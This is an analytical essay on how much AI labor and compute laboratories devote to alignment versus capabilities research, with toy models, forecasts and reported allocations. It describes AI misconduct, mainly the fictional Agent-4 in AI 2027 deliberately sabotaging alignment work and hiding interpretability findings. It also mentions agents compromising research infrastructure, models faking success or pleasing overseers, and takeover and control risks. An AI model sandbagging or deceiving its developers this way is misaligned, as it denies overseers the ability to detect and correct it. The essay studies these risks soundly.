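So Inference Magazine's conclusion can be right when AI labor is expensive, even if the AI is as good as human researchers. It stops being right once AI labor costs no more than about four times as much as a human expert. At that price, a laboratory should start moving chips from experiments to AI researchers, even if their ideas are no better than its staff's. The conclusion would hold at any price only if extra labor added nothing, which is the extreme case of σ near zero.

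Better researchers could also make the existing experiments more informative. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* calls this the scenario team's main answer to the objection that limited compute will slow progress. Skeptics respond that AI would have to surpass human researchers before it could use compute much better than they do. The team replies that faster thinking should help even without greater intelligence. It adds that most of the AI researchers it surveyed expected to work at least somewhat faster with AI help and no extra compute.

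Laboratories had rejected the idea that extra AI labor adds nothing by late 2026, when the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent time a day. The agents mostly did coding and monitoring, which can save experiment compute by catching bugs before a run starts. A laboratory could find that work worth paying for and still leave the choice of experiments to its human staff.

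## How would the safety share change the time alignment takes?

A laboratory's safety share is the fraction of its AI labor and experiment compute that goes to alignment and other safety research. A simple model illustrates how a larger share would change the time alignment takes, but its results aren't forecasts.

### Two teams

Suppose a laboratory has N researcher-equivalents. It gives a share s of them to alignment and puts the rest to work on capabilities. Each team's speed rises with its labor to the power λ, the parallelization exponent:

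alignment speed ∝ (sN)^λ

capabilities speed ∝ ((1 − s)N)^λ

Suppose 500 people work on alignment today and their research agenda would take 20 years at the current pace. Assume also that λ is 0.5 and N is 1 million, which is somewhat more than OpenAI's entire 2026 compute budget would buy if AI labor cost a tenth as much as a human expert's.

With a 3% share, as in AI 2027, alignment gets 30,000 researcher-equivalents, 60 times the present workforce. Research then goes about 7.7 times as fast as today (the square root of 60), so the agenda takes 2.6 years. With a 30% share, alignment gets 300,000 researcher-equivalents, research goes about 24 times as fast as today, and the agenda takes 0.8 years.

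With the larger safety share, the capabilities team shrinks from 970,000 to 700,000 and slows by only 15%, because it had nearly all the labor to begin with. The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ.

| λ | Agenda with a 3% share | Agenda with a 30% share | Slowdown of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.9 years | 2.9 years | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 0.8 years | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1.1 years | 0.2 years | 20% |

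The figure of 500 people is close to a published estimate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which is broader than alignment, in September 2025, and that the number was growing 21% a year. Commenters objected that the count covers only organizations focused on AI safety, so it misses many academics and Chinese institutes. If the real number were 1,000, a 3% share would multiply the workforce by only 30, and the agenda would take 3.7 years. Another commenter guessed that the number of capabilities researchers was growing 30% to 40% a year. If so, alignment's share of human researchers is shrinking.

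### Why a bigger workforce doesn't change who is ahead

Dividing one team's speed by the other's gives

alignment speed ÷ capabilities speed = (s ÷ (1 − s))^λ

N cancels out of the ratio. If more chips, cheaper tokens or higher capability per token help both kinds of research equally, they speed up both teams by the same factor, and only the safety share changes the ratio.

Suppose that with a million researcher-equivalents and a 3% safety share, the capabilities team needs 24 months to build a system that would be dangerous unless the alignment agenda is finished. The table shows when each team finishes.

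| Researcher-equivalents | Safety share | Alignment agenda finished | Dangerous system built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3% | 31 months | 24 months |
| 1 million | 30% | 10 months | 28 months |
| 100 million | 3% | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 100 million | 30% | 1.0 months | 2.8 months |

With a 3% safety share, alignment finishes too late whether the laboratory has 1 million researcher-equivalents or 100 million. The larger workforce cuts the delay from seven months to three weeks, but leaves people only weeks to notice the problem and respond.

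If the alignment agenda would take today's researchers 20 years, the two teams finish together at a safety share of about 5%, whatever the size of the workforce. The required share rises with the difficulty of alignment, to 17% if the agenda would take 40 years and 56% if it would take 100. An estimate of capability per token could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without changing these shares, provided the error was the same for both teams, but an equally large error about the difficulty of alignment would make the calculation useless.

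### When the size of the workforce matters after all

The cancellation depends on both teams having the same λ. If λ is 0.3 for alignment and 0.5 for capabilities, then 100 times as much labor makes alignment four times as fast and capabilities ten times as fast. Cheaper AI labor would then put alignment further behind. The laboratory would have to raise the safety share from 3% to 34% to restore the original ratio between the two speeds.

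The model also leaves out experiment compute, which a laboratory can divide differently from labor. Suppose alignment researchers keep the chips they have today, and labor substitutes for experiments about as well as it does for capital in American manufacturing (σ = 0.71, with equal weights on the two inputs). The agenda then takes 8.8 years with 3% of the AI labor and 6.5 years with 30%. If alignment gets ten times as much experiment compute as well as 30% of the labor, the time falls to 1.3 years. A laboratory could therefore assign a large part of its AI workforce to alignment and gain little, because the new researchers would not have enough chips for their experiments.

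Some steps take the same amount of calendar time however many researchers there are. A test of whether a model stays well behaved over three months takes three months. People have to review the evidence, and boards or regulators may have to approve a decision. If such steps make up two of the agenda's 20 years, the agenda takes 4.3 years with a 3% safety share and 2.7 years with a 30% share. With 100 million researcher-equivalents and a 3% share, it still takes 2.2 years, while the dangerous system arrives after 2.4 months unless slow steps, such as long training runs, also delay capabilities research.

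A laboratory might do less human review to save time. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the volume of AI-generated research could push reviewers to work faster and miss more mistakes. The agenda would then nominally finish sooner, but its conclusions would be less reliable.

### Adding customers and growing compute

Real laboratories also use compute to serve customers, and their supply of compute keeps growing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models both over an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The modelled laboratory initially gives 50% of its compute to capabilities, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

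As in the two-team example, capabilities research speeds up with the square root of its compute. Halving its share therefore cuts its pace by 29% at any given time and level of capability. But the period lasts only 4.1 months longer, because compute doubles every six months and the slowed laboratory has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages. If compute stayed constant, the delay would be 7.5 months.

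Extra safety compute speeds up safety learning less in this model than in the two-team one. Gan assumes that half of what a laboratory learns about safety at the original share requires no dedicated compute, since it comes from activities such as studying deployed models. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about 20%, compared with 41% if all of it followed the square-root rule. The rate of learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount. As the laboratory's compute grows, capabilities research gets faster while safety research doesn't, so the size of the workforce doesn't cancel out as it does in the two-team model.

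Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, as Gan (2026) stresses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan fitted this number to a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which assumes a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and around 40% under a system of safety cases. With that fit, safety research using all of a laboratory's compute would halve a given model's monthly risk in 2.9 months. At a 5% share, this would take about eight months, so 20 times as much compute makes safety research less than three times as fast.

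A laboratory can raise the safety share without slowing capabilities if it takes the compute from customers. In Gan's main scenario, keeping the safety share constant at nearly 15% means customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Spending more of that safety compute early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses, so they are more useful as an illustration of the tradeoff than as a measurement of it.

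Whether taking compute from customers does the least harm depends on what happens to the compute that capabilities research frees when it finishes. If customers can use it immediately, they lose a lot when capabilities research is delayed, so it is better to take the safety compute from them now. If chips set up for training can't readily serve customers, the delay does less harm, and some of the safety compute should come from capabilities research too.

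### Does alignment gain more from extra labor than capabilities does?

Alignment research could gain more from AI labor than capabilities research does if it depends less on experiments. A theorist can work with hardly any chips, while a capabilities researcher usually has to train a model to test an idea. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates safety research as much more limited by labor than capabilities research, although it predicts that capabilities will speed up first overall. But in the larger version of Anthropic's August experiment, chips for experiments cost about four times as much as inference.

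Alignment may also need solving only once. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and engineers can keep applying them with little further work. Computer security is an ongoing problem because each change in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. If alignment is like error correction, a laboratory has to finish only one agenda, whereas capabilities researchers always need another improvement. If it is like computer security, each more capable model brings new alignment work. Many problems are a mixture, with a large initial effort followed by a smaller permanent one.

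However, alignment may depend more on long chains of thought, as some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reportedly believe. If a line of reasoning takes one copy three months, raising the safety share from 3% to 30% would not shorten it, but would only let the laboratory try more lines of reasoning at once.

Alignment results are also harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, while alignment researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it does harm. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful one.

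Researchers in other sciences have the same trouble with judgment, but they can recover from their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity persuaded them it didn't exist. If alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, the first evidence of their mistake might be a catastrophe.

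A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, in which case no amount of effort by alignment researchers could remove the difference. The commenter reasoned that capabilities research ultimately has objective measures of success, such as revenue from AI or production of chips and electricity, and that its failures are rarely permanent, whereas the final judge in alignment is a person who may be wrong.

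*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) questions the assumption that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters rely on this assumption when they predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the obstacles are structural, so more intelligent researchers wouldn't necessarily remove them.

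The evidence that alignment gains a lot from AI labor comes mostly from Anthropic's experiments on problems that a program can score. Nobody has shown a comparable gain in deciding whether the resulting fixes would work on a much more capable system. Until someone does, it is risky to assume that alignment has the same λ as capabilities, and even a modest difference greatly increases the safety share a laboratory needs.

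### How the safety tax could rise and fall

Cotton-Barratt's "safety tax" is the ratio of what a developer has to invest in safety to what it invests in capabilities. The 30% safety share in the two-team example is therefore a tax of 43% (30/70).

The tax needed to avoid a catastrophe can change as capabilities advance. Cotton-Barratt draws it as a curve that typically rises to a peak, when the problem is hardest, and then settles at a lower level. Progress in most technologies doesn't greatly affect people's ability to do safety research. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone study the risks of solar panels. With AI, each advance may automate part of safety research, part of capabilities research, or both, and the required tax depends on which kind of research benefits more.

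Suppose, in the two-team model, that a 3% safety share is enough when AI is equally good at alignment and capabilities research. If the same compute then does ten times as much capabilities work as alignment work, the laboratory needs a 24% share to keep the same ratio of useful labor. If it instead does ten times as much alignment work as capabilities work, 0.3% is enough.

Cotton-Barratt expects the peak to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power, and the companies running them would be watching for attempts. Somewhat more capable systems would be more dangerous, and their research skills could be very uneven. They might do superhuman work in a field with good metrics, such as capabilities research, but poor work in fields that require judgment. By the time AI is far beyond human ability,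 researchers (probably AI researchers) may have worked out general methods for aligning it, and AI may be good enough to automate every kind of research.

The last part of this scenario is the most speculative because it assumes that AI will learn to do research that people can't easily check and that the world will get safely through the peak. If the general pattern is right, a laboratory that keeps its safety share constant could spend enough at first but far too little when it matters most. A share averaged over several years would hide this problem.

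### The race between safety and capabilities

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the same problem as a race between a developer's "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has built, and its "safety range", the levels of capability it can handle safely. The developer loses control if the frontier moves outside the range.

More capable AI speeds up capabilities research, which produces still more capable AI. If the developer can use that AI safely, it also speeds up safety research, which lets the developer safely use the next generation. For the developer to stay in control, the safety feedback loop has to outpace the capabilities feedback loop or help people restrain it. If people still have to do most alignment research while AI does most capabilities research, Carlsmith expects AI capabilities to quickly exceed what developers can handle safely, unless developers restrain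 capabilities development for a long time.

A developer that stops building more capable AI also stops getting better AI alignment researchers. Its existing ones can keep working, but the second feedback loop stalls.

Safety labor can do useful work besides research that expands the safety range. Carlsmith also lists risk evaluation, which means tracking how dangerous a new system would be, and capability restraint, the ability to slow or stop development when necessary. For example, AI could help design ways to monitor chips so that countries could verify an agreement to slow down. In the two-team model, this work could delay the dangerous system even if it did nothing to finish the alignment agenda.

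One commenter found the safety range too vague because a company that did everything right might be able to handle much more capable AI than it can given its actual coordination problems. Carlsmith replied that he had left out this and other distinctions for simplicity. But this one matters for the safety share, because a laboratory could finish an alignment agenda and still fail to apply the results properly.

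Competition could slow the safety loop by reducing the safety share. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing encourages developers to put most of their human and AI labor into capabilities, and also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

### When is an extra month most useful?

Carlsmith describes a possible "sweet spot", in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but can't yet overpower humanity, given people's precautions. Slowing down at that point would help safety research more than slowing down earlier, because much better researchers would be using the time. But he isn't sure the sweet spot exists. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or progress might be so fast that the sweet spot hardly lasts.

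In the two-team model, suppose the capabilities team would take six months to cross the sweet spot with a million researcher-equivalents and 18 days with 100 million. If N cancels, alignment researchers would get as much done in the 18 days as in the six months. But 18 days would be too short for a three-month test or a careful review by people.

The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in the transition, when risks are higher and AI researchers are better. It has proposed minimum compute shares of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. But it notes that any constant limit on capabilities compute adds most of the time at lower levels of capability, when it is less valuable. It would prefer rules based on assessed risk if assessors could judge the risk well, since such rules would slow development most when the danger was greatest.

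Gan finds a reason to do more safety research early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces the risk from every later model. This conclusion can change if the productivity of safety research rises much faster as AI improves, as the AI Futures Project expects. A laboratory could also follow both pieces of advice by raising its safety share now and saving its ability to slow down for later.

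When compute is growing, delaying capabilities work also frees compute for safety. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that starts its capabilities work a year late can follow the original path, one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could spend the first year and much of the freed compute on safety. The laboratory can accept the delay only if no competitor overtakes it.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* considers a cautious coalition that leads by some number of months. The coalition keeps its lead until further progress would create a serious risk of AI takeover, then stops capabilities work and puts all its effort into alignment. In the two-team example, a 100% share of a million researcher-equivalents would finish the 20-year agenda in 5.4 months, so a six-month lead would be just enough but a three-month lead would be too short. If two years of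 the agenda were tests, reviews and decisions that AI couldn't speed up, even a two-year lead wouldn't be enough.

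## How much AI labor would laboratories give to safety?

Outsiders know roughly how much compute the leading AI companies have, but not how much of it goes to safety research. Epoch AI estimated from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, but didn't separate safety from other research. The safety shares that people cite are mostly assumptions in forecasts, promises by companies, or proposals by people who want more safety research. They are also shares of different quantities, so one source's 3% isn't directly comparable to another's 20%.

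### Where the 3% comes from

In the compute forecast for AI 2027, alignment's share of internal compute falls from 5% in 2024 to 4% in 2025 and 3% in 2026 and 2027. Internal compute includes synthetic data, experiments and AI researchers, but not training runs or serving customers. It grows from 25% to 63% of all compute, so alignment's share of all compute rises overall.

| Period | Total compute (H100-equivalents) | Alignment's share of internal compute | Alignment's share of all compute | Alignment compute (H100-equivalents) |
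|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 5% | 1.3% | 3,100 |
| 2025 | 1 million | 4% | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 2026 | 4 million | 3% | 0.9% | 36,000 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 7 million | 3% | 1.4% | 99,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 15 million | 3% | 1.9% | 280,000 |

Compute for alignment grows about 90-fold over the period, while internal compute for capabilities grows about 150-fold. Dean calls the whole breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast. He explains how he arrived at most of the rows, but not the alignment row.

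If the company divides its AI researchers in the same proportion, 9,000 of the 300,000 copies work on alignment in early 2027, and 18,000 of 600,000 at the end of the year. Dean also sets aside 3% of all compute in early 2027 for monitoring, in which cheaper models check what other models write. Counting monitoring as safety would raise safety's share of all compute in that quarter from 1.4% to 4.4%.

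### What the scenario's two endings assume

The forecast's figures for the end of 2027 apply only to the ending in which the leading company, OpenBrain, keeps racing. In AI 2027's main text, the story splits into two endings in October 2027, after OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring for Agent-4, so work can continue at almost full speed. In the slowdown ending, an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down instead.

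The slowdown ending describes changes in staff and in the models OpenBrain is willing to use, but not how much compute alignment gets. In a footnote, AI 2027 estimates that real companies had between zero and a few dozen researchers working on how to align superhuman AI. It gives OpenBrain's most secure group about ten researchers with at least a year's experience. After the vote, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise, and hundreds more join by January 2028. AI systems still do most of the intellectual work, but people read the experiment reports and argue about them, because they don't fully trust the AI.

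OpenBrain also shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70-fold, and trains a more transparent model that speeds it up only 20-fold. By December it has lost its lead. It regains the lead because the US government closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells OpenBrain most of their compute, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. A real company that gave up its lead for safety could not count on this kind of government help.

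The story also shows how a headcount can mislead when the workers are misaligned. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might solve the alignment problem or expose its plans. It has mostly worked out how to interpret a model's internal computations, but it hides the results. If 3% of Agent-4's 300,000 copies worked on alignment, a headcount would still include 9,000 alignment researchers. OpenBrain could have raised the share to 30% and still learned little from them about Agent-4.

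### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and let researchers request extra chips between reviews, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

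One source told Kahn that nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could have told before the final year whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

The words "secured to date" mattered even more, because OpenAI's compute was growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is about 21,000. If OpenAI had given the team 21,000 H100-equivalents and kept them there, they would have made up 5% of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. (The true base could have been smaller, since OpenAI made the promise in July, or larger, if "secured" included chips it had ordered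 but not yet received.)

According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the team actually got around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This is close to AI 2027's assumption for 2024 of 5% of internal compute, which comes to 1.3% of the total. The comparison is rough because other OpenAI teams also worked on safety, and old chips do less work than new ones.

Sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left nobody with enough influence to argue for the team's share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Either way, the team had to argue against other teams for its share every three months.

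*Exodus at OpenAI* (Fortune, August 2024) reported that the company had also lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The Superalignment team had only about 25 members, so the full 20% would have given each of them more than 800 H100-equivalents. Today a team that small could use most of a large allocation to run AI researchers, so compute is a much bigger part of what a company gives or withholds when it decides how much to devote to safety.

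### Proposals for a larger share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Safety and ethical use covers more than alignment, and the budgets include salaries as well as chips. If a company used half its compute for research and half to serve customers, a third of its research compute would be about 17% of its total.

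Other figures refer to the period when AI does much of the research itself. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum of 25% for published safety research. Gan uses 5% as a starting point for modeling a laboratory at full speed, but this is a scenario assumption, not an estimate of what any company spends.

The table applies these figures to OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion and converts the results into AI labor at $22 per agent-hour. That rate comes from Anthropic's weak-to-strong study and includes the cost of experiments.

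| Figure | Kind | Share of all compute | Agents working around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, for 2026 | Assumption | 0.9% | 2,300 |
| Superalignment team, as reported | Press report | 1% to 2% | 2,600 to 5,200 |
| Gan's starting point | Assumption | 5% | 13,000 |
| A third of research budgets | Proposal | 17% | 43,000 |
| OpenAI's pledge, if it had applied to all later compute | Promise | 20% | 52,000 |
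| AI Futures Project's minimum | Proposal | 25% | 65,000 |

The largest figure for the safety share is 28 times the smallest. This range matters a lot because, in the two-team model, the safety share affects which team finishes first and the size of the workforce does not.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted a model

OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration has the most detailed data on how a laboratory moves compute in response to a safety rule. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure environments.

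In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

For a 17.2% rise in the other models' chips to equal 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. So of every 100 chips in these workloads, about 25 were used for Astra and 75 for other models. The restriction took about 15 chips away from Astra, but other models gained about 13, so the total fell by only about 2%.

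OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with staff reports that researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, which was its purpose. But the data suggest that restricting one model would have slowed capabilities research as a whole much less than the 59% implies.

The episode's implications for the safety share are less clear. OpenAI didn't report how much of the extra work on other models was safety research. The figures cover one week and only certain reinforcement learning workloads, so they don't show whether the missing 2% went to safety teams or customers, or sat idle. They also count chips rather than progress. If researchers switched to experiments they considered less valuable, capabilities research slowed by more than 2%.

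The Next Web article *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that this happened "inside one company that wanted it to work". A company that resented a rule would presumably try harder to get around it.

A government that wanted restrictions to produce more safety research would probably have to say where the freed chips should go. If all 15 chips taken from Astra had gone to alignment, alignment would have gained 15% of these workloads, five times the share that AI 2027 assumes. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use compute affected by new controls.

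According to the same report, most of the compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. The company had just had a serious incident, and the work was a condition for resuming normal training. This shows that a laboratory can quickly redirect a lot of compute to safety when it can't proceed otherwise, but much of the work was probably security testing rather than research on aligning future systems.

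### Why would a company use AI labor for alignment?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, has asked why companies would use human-level AI for alignment research at all. They could use it to build a better model before their competitors do. Plans to automate alignment research often assume that companies will choose alignment research instead once the AI is good enough.

One reason laboratories might give AI labor to safety is that misaligned models are bad products. Customers don't want an agent that reports success when it has failed, or one that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports a stronger version of this argument from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence developers have in their monitoring. Developers now watch for misbehavior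 partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable. If a company can't use its best model until it trusts the monitoring, safety research also speeds up capabilities.

This gives companies a reason to fix problems they can see, but much less reason to look for problems that would appear only in a more capable system, or to spend months checking a model that seems fine. In AI 2027, OpenBrain patches the bad behavior it notices and assumes the underlying problem is under control. Its models get better at pleasing their overseers, and they sell as well as honest models would until something goes badly wrong.

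Another answer is that capabilities research may run short of experiment compute before it runs short of AI labor. Extra labor would then add little to capabilities, so a company could assign it to alignment with almost no loss to capabilities. Suppose capabilities labor has grown 1,000-fold while experiment compute has stayed the same, and that labor substitutes for experiments as easily as it does for capital in American manufacturing (σ = 0.71, with equal weights and a λ of 0.5). Raising the safety share of AI labor from 3% to 30% would then slow capabilities by only about 3%, compared with 15% in the two-team model, which ignores experiments.

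However, the spare researchers in this argument might never exist, because AI researchers also run on chips. If a company has more AI labor than it can use, it can run fewer copies and use their chips for experiments. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which the company can shift between customers and its own research. In Dean's forecast, AI researchers stay at 6% of compute to leave enough chips for experiments.

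Laboratories are more likely to have spare inference capacity if chips aren't fully interchangeable. In AI 2027, the company runs its AI researchers on chips designed for inference, which would probably be less useful for training experiments. Anthropic also warns in its filing that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. In that case, a laboratory could give some inference capacity to alignment while giving up little else, though the alignment researchers would still need chips for their own experiments.

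Companies say they will give AI labor to safety. OpenAI writes that it is pursuing automated research partly because this could help solve alignment, and that it is working to scale up safety measures alongside capabilities. It also says it can't assume that safety will keep pace, and that it will slow or stop development if the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI doesn't attach a number to these intentions. It did commit to a number in 2023, but by Kahn's account it gave the team far less.

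Even a laboratory that sincerely intends to give AI labor to safety needs compute to serve its customers. When OpenAI's image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, the company moved "a bunch of compute from research" to its products, according to remarks quoted by Gizmodo. It is unclear from the remarks whether safety research lost any compute. But laboratories can usually delay research for a week more easily than they can make paying users wait, so any research team without a protected budget could lose compute in the same way.

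Customers don't use most of the compute at every laboratory, though. Gan reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A laboratory with so much research compute can move some of it to safety without delaying capabilities very long. In Gan's model, once research takes more than about 64% of compute, taking compute for extra safety work from capabilities research does less harm than taking it from services, even for customers.

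Competition pushes laboratories to give less AI labor to safety. In AI 2027, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 argue, correctly within the story, that the evidence against it is inconclusive and that the Chinese rival is only two months behind. A company in that position might want to spend more on safety but decide not to unless it expected its rivals to do the same. Pachocki hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards, and he wants their present voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. But he also thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defense, and many companies could give that reason for not slowing down first.

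### What could outsiders check?

An outsider can estimate a company's total compute from its electricity use and cloud spending, and its accounts sometimes show how much goes to research. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that chip monitoring could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. None of these methods shows what the work is for. A training run that teaches a model to resist hidden instructions uses the same chips in the same way as one that teaches it to write better code.

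Even someone with full access to a laboratory's records would find many projects hard to classify. Weak-to-strong research could help people align superhuman systems and also help a company train a better product. Monitoring catches dangerous behavior, but it also lets a company use a more capable model sooner. A single reinforcement learning run can reward a model for both honesty and finishing its work.

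Suppose an auditor draws a random sample of 400 jobs, weighted by the compute they used, and finds that 3% were purely safety research and another 10% served both safety and other purposes. The sampling error on the 3% is less than two percentage points either way. But the safety share could be 3% or 13% depending on how the auditor counts the mixed jobs, and a larger sample wouldn't settle it. A company that had promised 10% could claim to have kept its promise, while a critic could say it had delivered less than a third of that amount.

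The effect of a fixed safety share also depends on how much safety work advances capabilities. Gan finds little downside to committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, if that research doesn't advance capabilities. If it does, a larger share could bring dangerous systems closer as well as making them safer, and a regulator would need to know how large this effect is before setting the share.

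Staff numbers are easier to collect than compute shares, but they will become less informative as agents do more of the work. A team of 25 people has far less labor if each person supervises one agent than if each supervises 100. OpenAI already publishes how much its median researcher spends on agents. If it also reported that figure for its safety teams, along with their experiment compute, outsiders could see whether those teams were getting their share of the new labor. They would still have to trust the company's definition of a safety team.

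A requirement to publish would make companies less inclined to relabel capabilities work as safety research. The AI Futures Project's 25% minimum counts only safety research that a company makes public, so a company that relabeled its capabilities work would have to show it to its competitors. Outside researchers could also judge whether the results were useful. But some real safety research, such as a method for getting past a monitor, is dangerous to publish, and a company would get no credit for it unless an auditor could see it in private.
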